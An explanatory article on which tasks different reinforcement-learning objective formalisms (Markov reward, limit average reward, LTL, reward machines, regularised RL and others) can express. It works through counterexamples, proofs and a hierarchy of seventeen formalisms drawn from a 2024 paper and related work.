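# The expressivity of objective-specification formalisms in reinforcement learning

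## What does it mean for a formalism to express a task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its behaviour by trial and error. Someone has to tell the learner, in a formal language, what counts as better. The usual language is reward, a number for each step that the learner tries to accumulate. Alternatives include a logical statement that should come out true and an average over the very long run. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2024) compared 17 of these languages, which they call formalisms, to find out which objectives each can express. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first formalism can express everything the second can.

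Many pairs of formalisms are incomparable, because each can express objectives that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues also argue that none of the 17 is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. As they note, one of the 17 does express every task by definition, because it is a ranking of every possible way of behaving.

### Environments, policies and returns

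An environment consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T$ that give the chance of landing in each next state after an action, and a distribution $I$ over starting states. It contains no objective. Textbooks usually combine the environment and the objective in a Markov decision process. Separating them lets one change the language used to specify the objective while holding the environment fixed.

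A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if these probabilities depend only on the current state. Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary policies, because common algorithms such as Q-learning (which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state) produce them. Running a policy in an environment produces a trajectory, an infinite sequence of states and actions $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. Both the policy and the environment can be random, so a policy usually gives a probability distribution over trajectories.

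A Markov reward function $R(s, a, s')$ attaches a number to each single transition, whatever came before it. To add up infinitely many rewards, one picks a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 (1 excluded) and multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, and a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The discounted sum is the return of the trajectory. Averaging it over the trajectories that a policy produces gives the policy's expected return:

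$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The one-choice environment will serve as a small example throughout. In it, the learner picks A or B once. Trajectories are infinite by definition, so the learner then stays forever in an end state with no choices and zero reward. A policy here is a single number $p$, the probability of picking A. Suppose picking A gives a reward of 1 and picking B gives 0. The policy's expected return is $p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$, so this reward ranks policies by $p$, with "always A" at the top and "always B" at the bottom.

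If A earns $a$ and B earns $b$, a policy that chooses A with probability $p$ has expected return $b + (a-b)p$. Because this is linear in $p$, every choice of $a$ and $b$ gives one of three rankings: choosing A more often is better, choosing B more often is better, or all policies tie.

### Tasks as rankings

Subramani and colleagues define a task as a policy ordering, which is a ranking of all the policies in an environment, with ties allowed. This ranking is a total preorder, meaning that any two policies can be compared and strict preferences never form a cycle. The task depends only on the ranking, so in the one-choice environment, rewards of 1 and 0 specify the same task as rewards of 50 and 7. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make this point with a distinction from linguistics. They treat a reward function as syntax whose meaning is a preference over policies.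 A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning when they give the same preference.

Write $Ord_X(E)$ for the set of policy orderings that formalism $X$ can produce in environment $E$. For Markov reward in the one-choice environment, that set has the three members just listed. Formalism $X$ is at least as expressive as $Y$ if it can produce every ordering that $Y$ can, in every finite environment:

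$$X \succeq_{EXPR} Y \iff \forall E \in Envs,\; Ord_X(E) \supseteq Ord_Y(E)$$

Because the relation must hold in every environment, one ordering in one environment that $Y$ can express and $X$ cannot is enough to refute it. Proving it requires a method for turning any objective written in $Y$ into an equivalent one written in $X$, in any environment. The method may use the details of the environment, so the relation leaves open whether a single specification would carry over from one environment to another.

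Comparing objectives only by their optimal policies is more familiar, but it ignores how they rank the other policies. That ranking matters because training sometimes cannot reach the optimum, and an objective that specifies only the best policy gives no guidance on which of the others to prefer. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of a textbook grid world with a goal cell and a fire cell. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour, but not whether walking straight into the fire is any worse than standing still at the start.

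Abel and colleagues also propose a compromise, the set of acceptable policies, in which the designer sorts policies into good and bad without ranking those within each class. Subramani and colleagues point out that any difference between formalisms that appears in acceptable sets must also appear in full orderings, so comparing orderings is the more sensitive test. They also chose orderings to stay close to decision theory, where the standard question is which preference orderings a utility function can represent.

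The drawback of this sensitivity is that a formalism can fail to express an ordering exactly and still produce exactly the behaviour the designer wanted. In the one-choice environment, for example, no Markov reward produces the ordering that puts "always A" first and ties everything else, since it is not among the three. Yet a designer who only wants the learner to pick A can reward A, and a learner that optimises well will pick it.

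### Six formalisms in practical use

Six of the 17 formalisms are close to what practitioners use. Each gives every policy a score $J(\pi)$ and ranks policies by that score. The expectations in these scores are taken over the trajectories that the policy produces.

| Formalism | Score $J(\pi)$ | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$ | Add up discounted rewards, then average over trajectories |
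| Limit average reward | $\lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$ | Average reward per step in the long run, with no discounting |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(\xi)]$, where $\varphi(\xi)$ is 0 or 1 | Probability that a statement about the trajectory is true |
| Reward machine | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$, with $R_t = \delta_R(u_t,u_{t+1})$ | As Markov reward, but a finite automaton with states $u$ follows the history and switches the reward function |
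| Regularised RL | $J_{MR}(\pi) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t F(\pi(s_t))\right]$, where $J_{MR}$ is the Markov reward score from the first row | Markov reward minus a penalty on the policy's action probabilities |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | $f\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\right)$ | Compute the expected return, then pass it through any function $f$ |

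An LTL statement combines transitions using "not", "and", "or" and four words about time: "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". "State 5 is never reached" and "the learner picks A" are both LTL statements. In the one-choice environment, the learner picks A with probability $p$, so LTL can express the task "more A is better" with the second statement, and Markov reward can express the same task with a number.

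Reward machines are for objectives with stages. Suppose a robot should fetch coffee and then take it to an office, and the environment's states record only the robot's location. The robot should earn reward for entering the office only if it has already been to the coffee machine. A reward machine tracks this with an automaton that has one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee", and it applies a different reward function in each.

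In regularised RL, $F$ can be any function of the probabilities that the policy gives to actions in the current state, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. A common choice penalises predictable behaviour, which encourages the policy to spread probability across actions. The function $f$ in the last row is applied to the policy's expected return rather than to the return of each trajectory, and it need not be smooth or increasing. For example, if A earns 1 and B earns 0, a policy that chooses between them by flipping a fair coin has an expected return of one half, so an $f$ that peaks at one half ranks that policy highest.

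Reward machines, regularised RL and outer nonlinear Markov reward can each express everything that Markov reward can. The score is the ordinary expected return when a reward machine has a single state, when $\alpha = 0$ in regularised RL, and when $f$ is the identity function in outer nonlinear Markov reward.

### Where the question came from

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the learner receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if one accepts both this hypothesis and John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

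Sutton did not define "goal", so the hypothesis was too imprecise to prove or refute. Abel and colleagues made it more precise by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learner, Bob, and must convey it through a Markov reward. They then ask what a task is and whether a reward can convey it. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length. An ordering of trajectories could express that Alice wants Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. All the policies are deterministic, so each always picks the same action in a given state. A reward realises a task if the resulting returns satisfy the task's constraints. For a set of acceptable policies, the strict version requires all of them to tie for the highest return, while a looser version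 only requires each of them to have a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

For each of the three notions, they proved that some environment and task exist for which no Markov reward realises the task. Roughly, this happens when a task distinguishes between policies whose values are too closely linked under any Markov reward to allow that distinction. Their simplest example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies satisfy it, and no Markov reward gives all four a higher value than every other policy. Letting Alice choose the discount factor does not make every such task expressible, and neither does letting her choose the transition probabilities.

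The theorem is about what can happen in some environments. Abel and Ho later restated it informally as holding in any finite environment. The 2021 proof does not establish this, and the claim is false as stated, because an environment with one state and two actions has only two deterministic policies, and a reward can rank those however Alice likes.

The positive half of the 2021 work is a method for finding the reward when it exists. It relies on expected return being linear in the reward. For each policy, compute $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Write the reward as a list of numbers too, one per state and action, and the policy's expected return is the dot product $R \cdot \rho_\pi$. The demand that $\pi_1$ beat $\pi_2$ becomes a linear inequality,

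$$R \cdot \rho_{\pi_1} \geq R \cdot \rho_{\pi_2} + \epsilon,$$

and a linear program looks for the $R$ that satisfies all such demands with the largest margin $\epsilon$. If no positive margin is possible, no reward realises the task. (Without the margin, a reward of zero everywhere would pass, since all policies would tie.) For acceptable sets there is a shortcut: Alice need only compare the good policies with the bad ones that differ from some good policy in a single state. Any other bad policy can reach the optimum through a series of one-state improvements, and that path has to cross this fringe, so beating the fringe means beating everything beyond it.

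These algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the task as Alice writes it down, which can be very large. A full ranking of deterministic policies has up to $|A|^{|S|}$ entries, which is more than a million for ten states and four actions. The result also requires that rewards can take infinitely many values. If rewards are restricted to a finite set of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so it is widely thought to have no efficient general method. Alice also has to know which environment Bob will be in, because Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

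They also checked how common the failures are. For each experimental setting, they drew 200 random acceptable sets, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and ran the algorithm on each. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, so the problem is not confined to hand-built examples. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the policies in them became less alike, although they warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose. In a second experiment, they trained Q-learning in the grid world with the fire. With a reward built by the algorithm, it quickly found one of two very cautious acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close to these policies but did not reach them. The comparison is uneven because the designed reward already encodes which policies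 Alice wanted.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward, with one dimension or several, to pick out a given set of acceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues studied preferences over finite histories of what the learner observes and does. They proved that a Markov reward can represent such preferences exactly when they satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about how preferences change when the same experience is added to the start of each history. Their discount factor may vary from one transition to the next, so the theorem does not directly settle what a reward with a constant discount can represent.

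Subramani and colleagues adopted the second of the 2021 notions, the ordering of policies, but required the ordering to be complete, whereas Abel and colleagues allowed partial ones. They also included stochastic policies as well as deterministic ones. They then examined which of these orderings can be expressed by Markov reward and by 16 other formalisms.

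## What can each formalism in practical use not express?

Subramani and colleagues give counterexamples for all six formalisms in practical use, in environments with at most four states. Each counterexample is a ranking of policies that one formalism cannot produce but another can. Several proofs compare only three or four policies, because a formalism that cannot order those correctly cannot produce any complete ranking that includes that order. In the examples below, the discount factor is 0.9 unless stated otherwise, $\succ$ means "ranks above", and $\sim$ means "ties with".

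### Acting differently in two states

The environment has two states, left and right, and two actions, A and B. Both actions take the learner to the other state, so it alternates between the two forever, starting in either with probability one half. AB is the policy that picks A in the left state and B in the right, and the names BA, AA and BB work the same way. The task is to act differently in the two states:

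$$AB \sim BA \succ AA \sim BB$$

Abel and colleagues used this task in their own proof that Markov reward has limits. They call it XOR, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both". Markov reward fails because of simple arithmetic. At every step the learner is equally likely to be in either state, so a policy's expected return is a sum of two separate parts, one for each state. For AB it is

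$$J(AB) = 5\,[R(\text{left}, A) + R(\text{right}, B)],$$

where the 5 is one half times the total discount weight of 10. The other three policies have the same formula with their own actions, and it follows that

$$J(AB) + J(BA) = J(AA) + J(BB),$$

since each side contains all four rewards exactly once. If AB and BA both scored higher than AA and BB, the left side would be larger than the right.

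A Markov reward cannot make the merit of an action in the left state depend on what the policy does in the right state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this for optimal policies. Any Markov reward yields a list of optimal actions for each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only listed actions in each state. If AB (A in the left state, B in the right) and BA are both optimal, both actions are on both lists, so AA and BB are optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

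Regularised RL fails in the same way. Its penalty depends only on what the policy does in the current state, so a deterministic policy incurs one fixed penalty whenever it picks A and another whenever it picks B. This is equivalent to changing the rewards for A and B, so the two sums are still equal. Limit average reward also fails, because the average reward per step is again half of one state's reward plus half of the other's.

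The remaining three formalisms can express the task:

- A reward machine can store the last action and give a reward of 1 whenever the current action differs from it. AB and BA then earn nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a return of 9, while AA and BB earn 0.
- In LTL, the statement "if the first action is A the next is B, and if the first action is B the next is A" is certain to be true under AB and BA and certain to be false under AA and BB.
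- In outer nonlinear Markov reward, give −1 for A in the left state and for B in the right, and +1 for the other two choices. The expected returns are −10 for AB, +10 for BA and 0 for AA and BB. Taking the absolute value gives 10, 10, 0 and 0.

Reward machines succeed because they have memory, which is also the main reason people use them. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes them as a recent trend for complex objectives that Markov rewards often cannot express.

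### Never leaving

Memory does not help with the next task. The learner starts in a state where it can stay or leave, and it can't return after leaving. A stationary policy is a single number $a$, the probability of leaving at each step. The task is to never leave, so $a = 0$ should rank first and all other policies should tie, whether $a$ is tiny or the policy leaves at once.

All policies with $a > 0$ can be treated as equally bad because, over an infinite trajectory, the learner is certain to leave the start state eventually. With $a = 0.001$, the chance that it is still there is about 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000, and this chance falls to zero in the limit. The LTL statement "the learner never leaves" therefore has probability 1 if $a = 0$ and probability 0 for every other policy, which is the wanted ranking.

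Limit average reward also works if each step that begins in the start state earns a reward of 1. The policy that always stays averages 1 per step. With $a = 0.001$, the learner collects a total of 1,000 on average, which comes to 0 per step over an infinite number of steps.

Discounting the same reward gives a different result. The expected return is

$$J(a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-a)^t = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1-a)},$$

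which is 10 for $a = 0$, about 9.91 for $a = 0.001$ and 1 for leaving at once. So a policy that is certain to leave scores almost as well as one that never does. Raising the discount factor only moves the problem to smaller values of $a$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, always staying scores 1,000 and $a = 0.001$ scores about 500, but $a = 0.000001$ scores about 999.

No other choice of reward helps, and neither does a reward machine. A simplified version of the proof goes like this. Suppose no reward is larger than $c$ in size, and compare the policy that always stays with one that leaves with a small probability $a$. Until the learner leaves, both policies produce the same history, so the machine is in the same state and gives the same rewards. The chance of leaving within the first $T$ steps is at most $Ta$, and rewards after step $T$ carry little weight because of discounting. Together these give

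$$|J(0) - J(a)| \leq \frac{2c}{1-\gamma}\,(Ta + \gamma^T).$$

Choosing a large $T$ and then a small enough $a$ makes the right side as small as we like, so the score changes continuously as $a$ approaches 0. If all policies with $a > 0$ have the same score, the policy with $a = 0$ must also have that score, so it cannot rank above them.

This continuity holds for Markov reward and reward machines, but not necessarily for the other two discounted formalisms. In outer nonlinear Markov reward, one can use the same reward of 1 per step and an $f$ that outputs 1 for an expected return of exactly 10 and 0 otherwise. In regularised RL, one can set all rewards to zero and replace the penalty with a bonus that applies only when the policy is certain to stay. Both constructions work because $f$ and $F$ can be any function, including a discontinuous one.

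### More than two grades

In an environment where nothing is random, a deterministic policy produces one trajectory, so its LTL score is either 0 or 1, and three such policies cannot all have different scores.

The smallest example has one state and three actions, A, B and C, that all lead back to it. The task is to rank "always A" first, "always B" second and "always C" third. Ranking A above B requires the statement to be false when the learner always picks B, but ranking B above C requires it to be true, so no single statement can express the full ranking. A Markov reward can express it. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C give returns of 10, 0 and −10, and long-run averages of 1, 0 and −1.

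In the grid world with a goal and a fire, if moves always succeed and the starting cell is fixed, no single LTL statement can rank both reaching the goal above standing still and standing still above walking into the fire. This limit applies only in settings without chance. If three actions reached a goal with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the statement "the learner reaches the goal" would rank all three.

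So reward machines can express the three grades, which LTL cannot, but only LTL can express "never leave". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as less expressive than LTL because they cannot express specifications over an infinite sequence. In that paper, reward machines are equivalent to regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in finite strings. Its comparison covers only which conditions on a trajectory each language can state, and no finite stretch of behaviour can confirm a condition like "never leave". A comparison of policy orderings also takes the numbers into account, and under that comparison neither formalism contains the other.

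### Early differences

Limit average reward does not depend on any finite number of steps at the start of an infinite trajectory. Subramani and colleagues use an environment with two routes from the start to the same end state, where the learner then stays forever. Limit average reward cannot express a preference for the upper route, because both routes receive the same score.

Suppose the upper route gives a reward of a million on the first step and all other rewards are zero. The average after $N$ steps is a million divided by $N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. Whatever the rewards along the way, both routes therefore have the same limit average, which is the reward per step in the end state. Markov reward expresses the task by giving 1 for entering the upper route, and LTL expresses it by requiring that the learner eventually visit that route. In the one-choice environment, if A and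 B lead to the same end state, limit average reward ranks all policies equally.

Sometimes this insensitivity is what the task requires, and then discounted formalisms can have trouble reproducing it. In another environment, the learner picks A or B in one state and moves to a second state, where it can either stay forever or go back and choose again. It starts in either state with probability one half. If it stays, it chooses between A and B at most once, and if it keeps going back, it makes that choice every other step. Writing "A, stay" for the policy that picks A and then stays, the task is

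$$\text{A, stay} \sim \text{B, stay} \succ \text{A, return} \succ \text{B, return}.$$

Limit average reward can express this with a reward of 2 for staying, 1 for A, and 0 for B and for returning. The averages are 2 for both policies that stay, 0.5 for "A, return" and 0 for "B, return". Under Markov reward, the two policies that stay can tie only if A and B have equal rewards, because even a single choice between them affects the discounted sum. But then the two policies that return also tie. The same argument applies to regularised RL, where the penalty again amounts to a fixed adjustment to the reward for each action.

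### Ties between equal expected returns

Under outer nonlinear Markov reward, two policies with the same expected return must tie, however strange the function $f$ is.

Suppose the task in the environment with one state and three looping actions is to use all three actions. Every policy that gives each action positive probability should rank above every policy that leaves one out. LTL expresses this with "A eventually happens, and B does, and C does". If the outer nonlinear objective gives the three actions rewards of 0, 1 and 2, an even mix of all three earns 1 per step on average, and so does an even mix of the first and the last. The two policies tie, although only one of them uses all three actions.

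Other rewards lead to the same problem. If the three rewards are all different, the middle one is a weighted average of the other two. With rewards of 0, 1 and 10, for example, picking the first action 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time earns 1 per step on average, the same as always picking the second. Mixing these two policies produces one that uses all three actions and still earns 1 per step on average. If two rewards are equal, moving all the probability from one of those actions to the other turns a policy that uses both into one that uses only one of them, without changing the expected return.

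A reward machine can separate the policies by recording which actions have occurred and giving a single reward of 1 once all three have. The policy that chooses the three actions with equal probability then scores about 0.64, and any policy that leaves out an action scores 0. The machine also ranks the policies that use all three actions, because some finish the set sooner than others, but the counterexample only requires that they all beat the rest. Regularised RL can express the task with a bonus for giving every action a positive probability.

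Regularised RL can also express a preference for policies that mix fewer actions. Suppose the learner chooses once among three actions, each leading to a different state, and the objective gives a bonus of 1 for each action that has probability zero. A policy that always picks the same action gets 2, a policy that mixes two actions gets 1, and a policy that mixes all three gets 0. Outer nonlinear Markov reward cannot produce this ranking either. It scores a policy by a function of its expected return, and a mixture's expected return is a weighted average of the returns of its actions. Some mixture therefore has the same expected return as a single action, and the two must tie.

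A different argument shows that it cannot express everything that limit average reward can. In the start state, actions A, B and C loop back and action X leads permanently to a second state. The reward per step is 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 4 in the second state. Any policy with some chance of picking X eventually reaches the second state, so its limit average is 4 no matter how long it loops first. All such policies tie for first place, followed by always choosing C, then B, then A.

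Now suppose that some outer nonlinear objective produces the same ranking, and consider the policies that pick A with probability $\theta$ and X otherwise. As $\theta$ goes from 0 towards 1, the expected return moves continuously from the return for crossing at once to the return for looping on A forever. All of these policies must tie, so $f$ must be constant over everything between those two returns. The same holds for B and C. That gives three looping returns, all different from each other and from the return for crossing at once, so at least two of them lie on the same side of it. The nearer of these two falls in a stretch where $f$ is constant, which means that one of the looping policies ties with the crossing policies. This contradicts the ranking. (Subramani and colleagues use a slightly larger task, with two actions in the second state.)

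### Preferences about probabilities

A trajectory function assigns an arbitrary number to each whole trajectory and scores a policy by the average of these numbers over the trajectories it produces. Markov reward, limit average reward, LTL and reward machines are all special cases, since each assigns a number to every trajectory. Therefore, none of the four can express a task that no trajectory function can express.

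Two such tasks exist in the one-choice environment. It has only two trajectories, one for each choice. If their numbers are $f_A$ and $f_B$, a policy that picks A with probability $p$ scores

$$J(p) = p f_A + (1-p) f_B.$$

This is linear in $p$, so trajectory functions can produce only the same three rankings as Markov reward.

This rules out, for example, the task "pick A with probability at least one half, and otherwise be indifferent". "Always A" must beat "always B", so $f_A > f_B$. But "always A" must also tie with a fair coin flip between A and B, so $f_A = \tfrac{1}{2} f_A + \tfrac{1}{2} f_B$, which holds only if $f_A = f_B$. Outer nonlinear Markov reward can express the task with a reward of 1 for A, 0 for B, and an $f$ that maps expected returns of at least one half to 1 and all others to 0.

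The other task is that "always A" and "always B" tie and both beat any mixture. A trajectory function always places a mixture between the two pure choices, or ties it with both. Regularised RL can express the task by giving A and B equal rewards and penalising entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. Entropy is zero for either pure choice and positive for every mixture. (This is the reverse of the usual penalty on predictable behaviour.)

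### Five incomparable formalisms

Seven of these tasks are enough to show that limit average reward, LTL, reward machines, regularised RL and outer nonlinear Markov reward are mutually incomparable, meaning that for any two of them, each can express some task that the other cannot.

| Task | Cannot express it | Can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer one of two routes to the same end state | Limit average | LTL, reward machines, regularised RL, outer nonlinear |
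| Rank three deterministic policies strictly | LTL | Limit average, reward machines, regularised RL, outer nonlinear |
| Never leave | Reward machines | Limit average, LTL, regularised RL, outer nonlinear |
| Act differently in two states | Regularised RL | LTL, reward machines, outer nonlinear |
| Prefer A to B only if the choice recurs forever | Regularised RL | Limit average |
| Use all three actions | Outer nonlinear | LTL, reward machines, regularised RL |
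| Cross over eventually, or else take the best loop | Outer nonlinear | Limit average |

Ordinary Markov reward is the only one of the six formalisms in practical use that cannot express any objective unique to it, because reward machines, regularised RL and outer nonlinear Markov reward can each express everything it can. It is incomparable with limit average reward and with LTL, meaning that in each pair, both formalisms can express some objectives that the other cannot.

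Subramani and colleagues state the result more strongly in the abstract of their 2024 paper, writing that each of the five formalisms "can express a task that the others cannot". This could mean that, for each formalism, there is a single task that none of the other four can express. In the appendix, they prove the result pairwise, using different tasks for different comparisons. The stronger claim is also true, but it needs a further argument.

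For LTL, we can combine four of the environments above (the two routes, "never leave", the two alternating states and the three looping actions) into one environment with four disconnected parts, where the learner starts in a random part. The LTL objective is to satisfy the statement for whichever part the learner is in. A rival formalism that expressed the resulting ranking would also have to correctly rank policies that differ in only one part. Each rival fails to do this in one of the four parts, so none can express the combined ranking. The same construction works for reward machines and limit average reward, with a different selection from the table.

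Regularised RL can give a bonus for each unused action among three. Outer nonlinear Markov reward cannot express this objective, as shown above, and neither can any trajectory function, because two pure choices tie and both rank above a mixture of them. For outer nonlinear Markov reward, the example is a version of the two-state task in which the learner acts only once, in a randomly chosen state, and then stops. Each trajectory then contains only one of the policy's two choices, so a trajectory function cannot compare them. Under any trajectory function and under regularised RL, the scores of AB and BA must have the same sum as those of AA and BB, which rules out the wanted ranking, but outer nonlinear Markov reward can still produce it by using the absolute value.

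## Can any formalism express everything, and at what cost?

One of the 17 formalisms, the bare ranking of policies, expresses every task by definition. Ten others lie between this extreme and the six in practical use. These ten score or rank something richer than a sum of rewards, such as a whole trajectory or the full distribution over trajectories. Subramani and colleagues proved that nine of the ten form three groups of three, and that the formalisms within each group are equally expressive.

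### Applying a function to a single return

Trajectory functions, which give each trajectory an arbitrary number, cover four of the six practical formalisms. Inner nonlinear Markov reward looks much more modest. It computes the discounted return of each trajectory, passes it through a function $f$, and only then averages:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right)\right]$$

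Inner nonlinear Markov reward applies $f$ to each trajectory's return before averaging, while outer nonlinear Markov reward averages first. The inner version is exactly as expressive as functions from trajectories to real numbers. The proof uses rewards and a discount factor that give every trajectory a different return, so $f$ can map each return to the number the trajectory function assigns to that trajectory.

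In the environment with one state and three looping actions, suppose A, B and C earn 0, 1 and 2, and the discount factor is 0.1. The return is then a decimal number whose digits list the actions, so a trajectory that begins A, B, C, C has a return that begins 0.122. To express "use all three actions", let $f$ output 1 if the digits 0, 1 and 2 all appear, and 0 otherwise.

With $n$ possible transitions, it is enough to give them the rewards $0, 1, \ldots, n-1$ and use any positive discount factor below $1/n$. Where two trajectories first differ, their rewards differ by at least 1. Discounted to that step, later differences add up to at most $(n-1)\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is less than 1, so they cannot cancel the first difference.

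Inner multi-objective RL, the last formalism in the group, computes the returns of several reward functions for each trajectory, applies $f$ to them jointly, and averages the results over trajectories. It includes the single-return version and is itself a kind of trajectory function, so it must be as expressive as the rest of the group.

An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has $10 \times 4 \times 10 = 400$ possible transitions, so the discount factor must be below 1/400. A reward one step away then counts less than 0.25% as much as an immediate one. A standard double-precision number holds about 16 decimal digits, enough to record roughly six transitions. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence relies on infinite precision and arbitrarily complex functions, and that in many practical situations one could reasonably treat trajectory functions as the most expressive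 of the three.

### One reward function per transition

Trajectory functions cannot express "pick A with probability at least one half", because an objective has to depend on the probabilities themselves to do so. A trajectory lottery is the probability distribution over trajectories that a policy produces, and a function of trajectory lotteries can assign any number to each lottery. Averaging a trajectory function over a lottery is one such function, so this formalism covers everything that trajectory functions can express. It also covers regularised RL and outer nonlinear Markov reward, and therefore all six formalisms in practical use.

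An occupancy measure seems to contain less information. It is a list of the same discounted counts that Abel and colleagues used in their linear program, but with one for each transition:

$$m_\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ s_{t+1}=s')$$

In the ten-state environment this is a list of 400 numbers, with no record of the order of events. For a stationary policy, though, the list determines the whole lottery if the discount factor is above zero. Write $m_\pi(s,a)$ for the total over all next states. As Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, point out, simple division recovers the policy in every state that it visits:

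$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} m_\pi(s,a')}$$

Together, the policy's behaviour in those states and the environment determine the probability of every trajectory, so functions of occupancy measures and functions of trajectory lotteries are equally expressive.

Outer multi-objective RL matches their expressivity too. It computes the expected returns of several reward functions and applies an arbitrary function to them. If each transition has its own reward function, equal to 1 for that transition and 0 for every other, then each expected return is one entry of the occupancy measure. Any function of the occupancy measure is therefore also a function of these expected returns.

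This construction needs 400 reward functions in the ten-state environment. Forty would be enough, one for each pair of state and action, because the environment already determines the probability of each next state. If every state is reachable, at least 30 are needed, because a policy then has 30 free probabilities, three in each state, and with fewer reward functions some different policies would have the same list of expected returns.

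The three formalisms in the remaining group each rank one type of object directly, without first turning it into a single number: occupancy measures, trajectory lotteries or lists of expected returns. Subramani and colleagues call the last of these formalisms generalised outer multi-objective RL. All three can be proved equally expressive in the same two steps.

### Why the top splits

A ranking of policies can express priorities that can't be represented by giving each policy a single number. Suppose the learner chooses A or B, then C or D, and then stays in an end state. A policy consists of the probability $p$ of choosing A and the probability $q$ of choosing C. The task ranks policies by $p$ and uses $q$ only to break ties. This is a lexicographic ordering, like the order of words in a dictionary.

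An ordering of occupancy measures can express this directly. A function of policies, which gives each policy an arbitrary real number, cannot. Suppose some function $J(p,q)$ did produce the ranking:

1. For each $p$, the score $J(p,1)$ must be higher than $J(p,0)$, so there is an interval of positive length between them.
2. Intervals for different values of $p$ cannot overlap, because every policy with a higher $p$ must beat every policy with a lower one.
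3. Every interval contains a fraction, so each value of $p$ would have a fraction of its own.
4. There are uncountably many values of $p$ between 0 and 1 but only countably many fractions, which is a contradiction.

The argument depends on the continuum of stochastic policies. The four deterministic policies in this example could have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Even with stochastic policies, the score $1000p + q$ orders two policies correctly whenever their values of $p$ differ by more than 0.001, and a Markov reward can produce that score.

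Functions of policies can distinguish some policies that orderings of occupancy measures cannot. If the "never leave" environment also has a choice between C and D in the state the learner enters after leaving, two policies that always stay may differ in what they would do there, although neither ever reaches that state. They produce the same trajectory and the same occupancy measure, so any ordering of occupancy measures must rank them equally. A function of policies can assign 1 to one and 0 to the other. Neither formalism can therefore express everything the other can, and only the bare policy ordering can express everything that either can.

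| Formalisms | What the designer specifies | Example they cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory functions, inner nonlinear Markov reward, inner multi-objective RL | A number for each trajectory, then averaged | Pick A with probability at least one half |
| Functions of occupancy measures, functions of trajectory lotteries, outer multi-objective RL | A number for each distribution over trajectories | Lexicographic priorities |
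| Orderings of occupancy measures, orderings of trajectory lotteries, generalised outer multi-objective RL | A ranking of distributions over trajectories | Preferences about unvisited states |
| Functions of policies | A number for each policy | Lexicographic priorities |
| Policy orderings | A ranking of policies | None |

In an arbitrary policy ordering, the fact that one policy ranks above another gives a learning algorithm no information about a third, however similar it is. Finding the best deterministic policy could therefore mean checking them all. Markov reward, by contrast, gives feedback on individual steps and suits dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by combining solutions to shorter ones. Abel and Ho observe that much of the history of reward has to do with these computational advantages rather than with expressivity.

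### What learning algorithms can guarantee

Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms in their diagram are intractable to optimise in general, but they do not analyse this. Proofs elsewhere show that difficulties already arise with much less expressive formalisms.

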